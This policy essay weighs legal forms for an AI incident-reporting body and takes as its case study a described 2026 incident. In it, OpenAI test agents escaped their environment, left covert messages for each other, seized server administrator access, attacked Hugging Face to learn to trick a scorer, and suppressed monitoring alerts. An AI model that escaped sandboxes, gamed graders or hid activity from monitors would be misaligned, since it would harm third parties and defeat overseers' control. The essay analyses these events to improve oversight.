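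After the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet in November 1988, the Pentagon's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). People who find a software flaw can report it to CERT/CC, which contacts the vendor and normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC cannot fine a vendor or make it repair anything, which is partly why vendors talk to it.

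Researchers at its host institute used Defense Department money to study Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. The FBI then subpoenaed data from that work and used it to identify a suspect, as a federal judge confirmed in 2016. The case did not involve flaw reports, but it showed that a research center's promise of confidentiality can fail when the police subpoena its files. An AI reporting office would need a statute that limits such subpoenas.

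Members of sector information-sharing centers pay dues and exchange warnings, sometimes anonymously. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set up these centers, and the banks' center opened in 1999. As in a consortium, some members receive warnings without sharing any. Centers can also lose outside funding. The center for state and local governments relied on money from the Department of Homeland Security until 2025, when the department ended its support and the center began charging for membership. Small towns with no security staff need the warnings most but are the most likely to drop out.

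The CVE catalog gives each publicly known software flaw a number, which defenders around the world use to be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE runs the catalog and depends on a single contract funded by Homeland Security to do so. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. The government extended it for 11 months at the last moment, and some of the catalog's board members announced a foundation to reduce its dependence on one government. No catalog of flaws in the behavior of AI models is as widely accepted. If someone starts one, at least two funders should pay for it, on contracts that end in different years.

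The Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate the causes of cyber incidents, with members from government and private companies. Its best work was a 2024 report on how Chinese hackers had read senior US officials' email on Microsoft's systems. The board called the intrusion preventable and criticized Microsoft's security culture. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken account of the likely cause and corrected it only months after admitting the error to the board.

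But the board had no subpoena power, and its private members had other jobs, some at companies that compete with those under review. No statute protected it either, and in January 2025 Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which ended the board in the middle of an investigation into Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. A similar board for AI would need a basis in law and full-time investigators.

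### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how an AI incident unfolds without a standing body to respond. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, with some safeguards off, when agents running on them escaped the test environment. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

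Several OpenAI teams had already seen parts of the problem. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders in charge of the July 5 response did not know about the agents' message board.

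A reporting office could have helped only if companies had to report every escape from a test environment, including harmless ones. An outside reader who saw three such reports from one company in six weeks would probably have been more worried than the three separate teams were. The office could have asked why the tests were restarting two days after responders had found agents in control of a server. Asking might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents then used a different flaw that nobody knew about.

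The office could also have warned other developers. OpenAI's notice to the software's maker covered the flaw itself, but competitors needed to know that agents under test were finding such flaws and using them together. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

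### Who noticed and who was told

The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. On July 16 it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which says it had hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

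On July 19, OpenAI staff began investigating an alert about the company's own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. On July 21, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* stresses that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts are incomplete, because the alert concerned OpenAI's network and linking it to Hugging Face required both companies' records. By then the FBI knew about the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG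 Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

A clearinghouse could have matched those records sooner. If Hugging Face had sent it the suspicious server names on July 16, and the clearinghouse had called the servers' owners, OpenAI might have learned the truth up to four days earlier. Hugging Face had already contained its part of the attack, but OpenAI had not. On July 19 agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which a call on July 16 or 17 might have prevented.

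The clearinghouse would have to answer on weekends. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Only OpenAI could contain its agents. It began stopping the tests soon after the July 19 alert, and by July 23 its teams reported that they had shut down everything that used the same family of models. They later found another version, which they shut down on July 29. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI committed to notifying the owners itself. A standing body could have kept its own list of victims, checked that each had been notified, and asked for evidence that every copy of the model had been shut down.

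### What METR could and could not see

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help its lawyers and invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16.

| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 26 to July 13 | The warning signs in May, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's network |
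| Agents' records | About 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to the systems that held the records |
| The main model | Transcripts of what it did | Any chance to run it, because OpenAI had encrypted it and taken it out of use |
| OpenAI's conduct | Conversations with nine researchers | A mandate to judge its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes |
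| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | Control over other nonpublic information, which OpenAI could redact |

The investigation still corrected the public account. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting them. Companies trying to prevent a repeat needed to know this, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

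METR is unusually open about how much it depended on OpenAI. For its first two visits it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but cannot rule it out. A standing body with a right to the records could have required a copy on July 5.

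The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents lied. An institution with its own budget could have used a different company's model.

That budget would have to be fairly large. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Three people working six days would add about $72,000 at Thomas's figure of $1 million a year each. California says that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Investigating each one as METR did would cost about $38 million, nearly four times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing center, not counting the time spent writing reports. A standing body would have to choose a few cases for full investigation and publish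 short factual summaries of the rest.

METR's most troubling disclosure, made in a footnote, is that its judgment calls during drafting and redaction were affected by worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and it was honest to admit the pressure. But any investigator who needs an invitation will feel the same pressure, however careful it is, and the only real remedy is a right of access.

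METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behavior, though they could publish the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. OpenAI contained the main model by locking it away, which also kept METR from testing it. A standing body could keep a copy in a secure laboratory, where investigators could test the model while it stayed contained.

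### What came out, and who sued

Hugging Face published its technical account on July 29, and OpenAI presented some findings at a security conference on August 5. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood released a 91-page report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not reveal the instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine that subject, so only OpenAI has published an account of what its staff knew and when.

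In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency. A summary in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although the main model was for internal use only. Officials would be less likely to make such mistakes if a neutral body published a page of agreed facts within a few days of an incident. Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24, five weeks after OpenAI had admitted responsibility (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

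California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

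The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. Courts have sometimes counted one violation per misled customer, which could make the total far larger.

The suit probably revealed more than voluntary disclosure did about how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But it also quotes OpenAI's later public admissions against the company, including one in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed, and some will advise publishing less.

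The best approach is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A prosecutor should have to prove a case from the company's own records, as if the report to the standing body did not exist. A company that reported late or left out important facts should lose that protection and pay a fine. Victims should keep their right to sue. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had good reason to report all of the incidents, and California could still have sued over inadequate safeguards.

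### What companies have to report now

California has the most relevant law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). According to the text on Counsel Stack, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or much sooner if there is an imminent risk of death. Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* notes that a developer may specify another reasonable schedule.

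The law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. An official from the emergency office testified at a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in dangerous ways, but only outside an evaluation, and this incident began inside one. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

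Even if the law had applied, 15 days would have been too long:

| If the 15 days had started on | What OpenAI knew | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A test had set off a security alert | July 12, the second day of the attack |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of a server | July 20, the day OpenAI made the connection itself |
| July 20 | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | August 4, two weeks after its public statement |

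A better rule would require a few facts within 24 hours and a fuller report within 15 days. The first report should cover only what happened, which systems the agents reached, who else may be at risk and whether the agents are still running. A company could provide this information before it understood the cause.

Other reporting duties are patchy. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, would require incident reports within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. A 2022 law directs the federal cybersecurity agency to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, but neither federal rule was written for an AI agent that escapes during a test.

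The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information-sharing center for AI. OpenAI's account of its first response a year later does not mention such a center. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats, and companies can voluntarily report to the Commerce Department's testing center. Neither arrangement gives a victim such as Hugging Face somewhere to call.

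Pressure for stronger rules grew as more cases came to light. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. CBS News described a later Anthropic disclosure as "the fourth of its kind". According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a hijacked German website that the company had not previously disclosed. OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed six more cases of worrying behavior by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

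State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, which would also have required yearly outside audits, in 2024. OpenAI opposed the earlier bill but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

The most useful amendment would broaden the trigger so that companies must report whenever an agent gains access to a system that nobody authorized it to use, even during a test and even if nobody is hurt. This would produce many minor reports, but most of them could be short, and together they could reveal the kind of patterns that OpenAI's separate teams missed.

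### How each legal form would host incident response

A federally funded research center would be good at receiving reports and issuing warnings, as CERT/CC has been for most of its history. Its staff could hold security clearances, so it could combine a company's report with intelligence about an attacker. But it couldn't compel a company to report or to shut down a model. Its sponsor might also let the funding lapse, as nearly happened to the CVE catalog, or allow investigators to search its files. If victims regularly reported incidents that the developer hadn't, that would be a sign that companies had stopped trusting the center.

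A consortium could warn its members fastest, because their security teams would already know each other. It could start with the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and add a phone line staffed around the clock. It should not investigate incidents, because members would be judging a competitor, or protecting one in the hope of the same treatment later. The most likely failure is that members would hear about a danger days before the hospitals and small companies that use their models. The consortium should therefore have to pass every serious warning to the other sectors' information-sharing centers within a day.

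A chartered corporation is the best of the four for investigating causes and publishing lessons. Congress could give it subpoena power, funding for several years and a rule that keeps its reports out of damages suits. An act of Congress would make it harder to shut down than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which a department could end by dismissing its members, although a president might still leave the corporation's seats empty. Congress might cut its budget in a year with few incidents, and its investigators might leave for AI companies. If it opened no investigations for a year while newspapers kept finding incidents, it would already have failed.

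A supervised self-regulatory organization could require every member to report incidents, and its supervisor could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. These powers make it the strongest of the four at containing harm. It would be the worst at getting candid reports, because it would also fine its members. It could keep incident reporting separate from its examiners, as with research, but engineers might not trust the separation until it had held up in a serious case. If the number of reports fell sharply after the first large fine, members would probably be hiding incidents.
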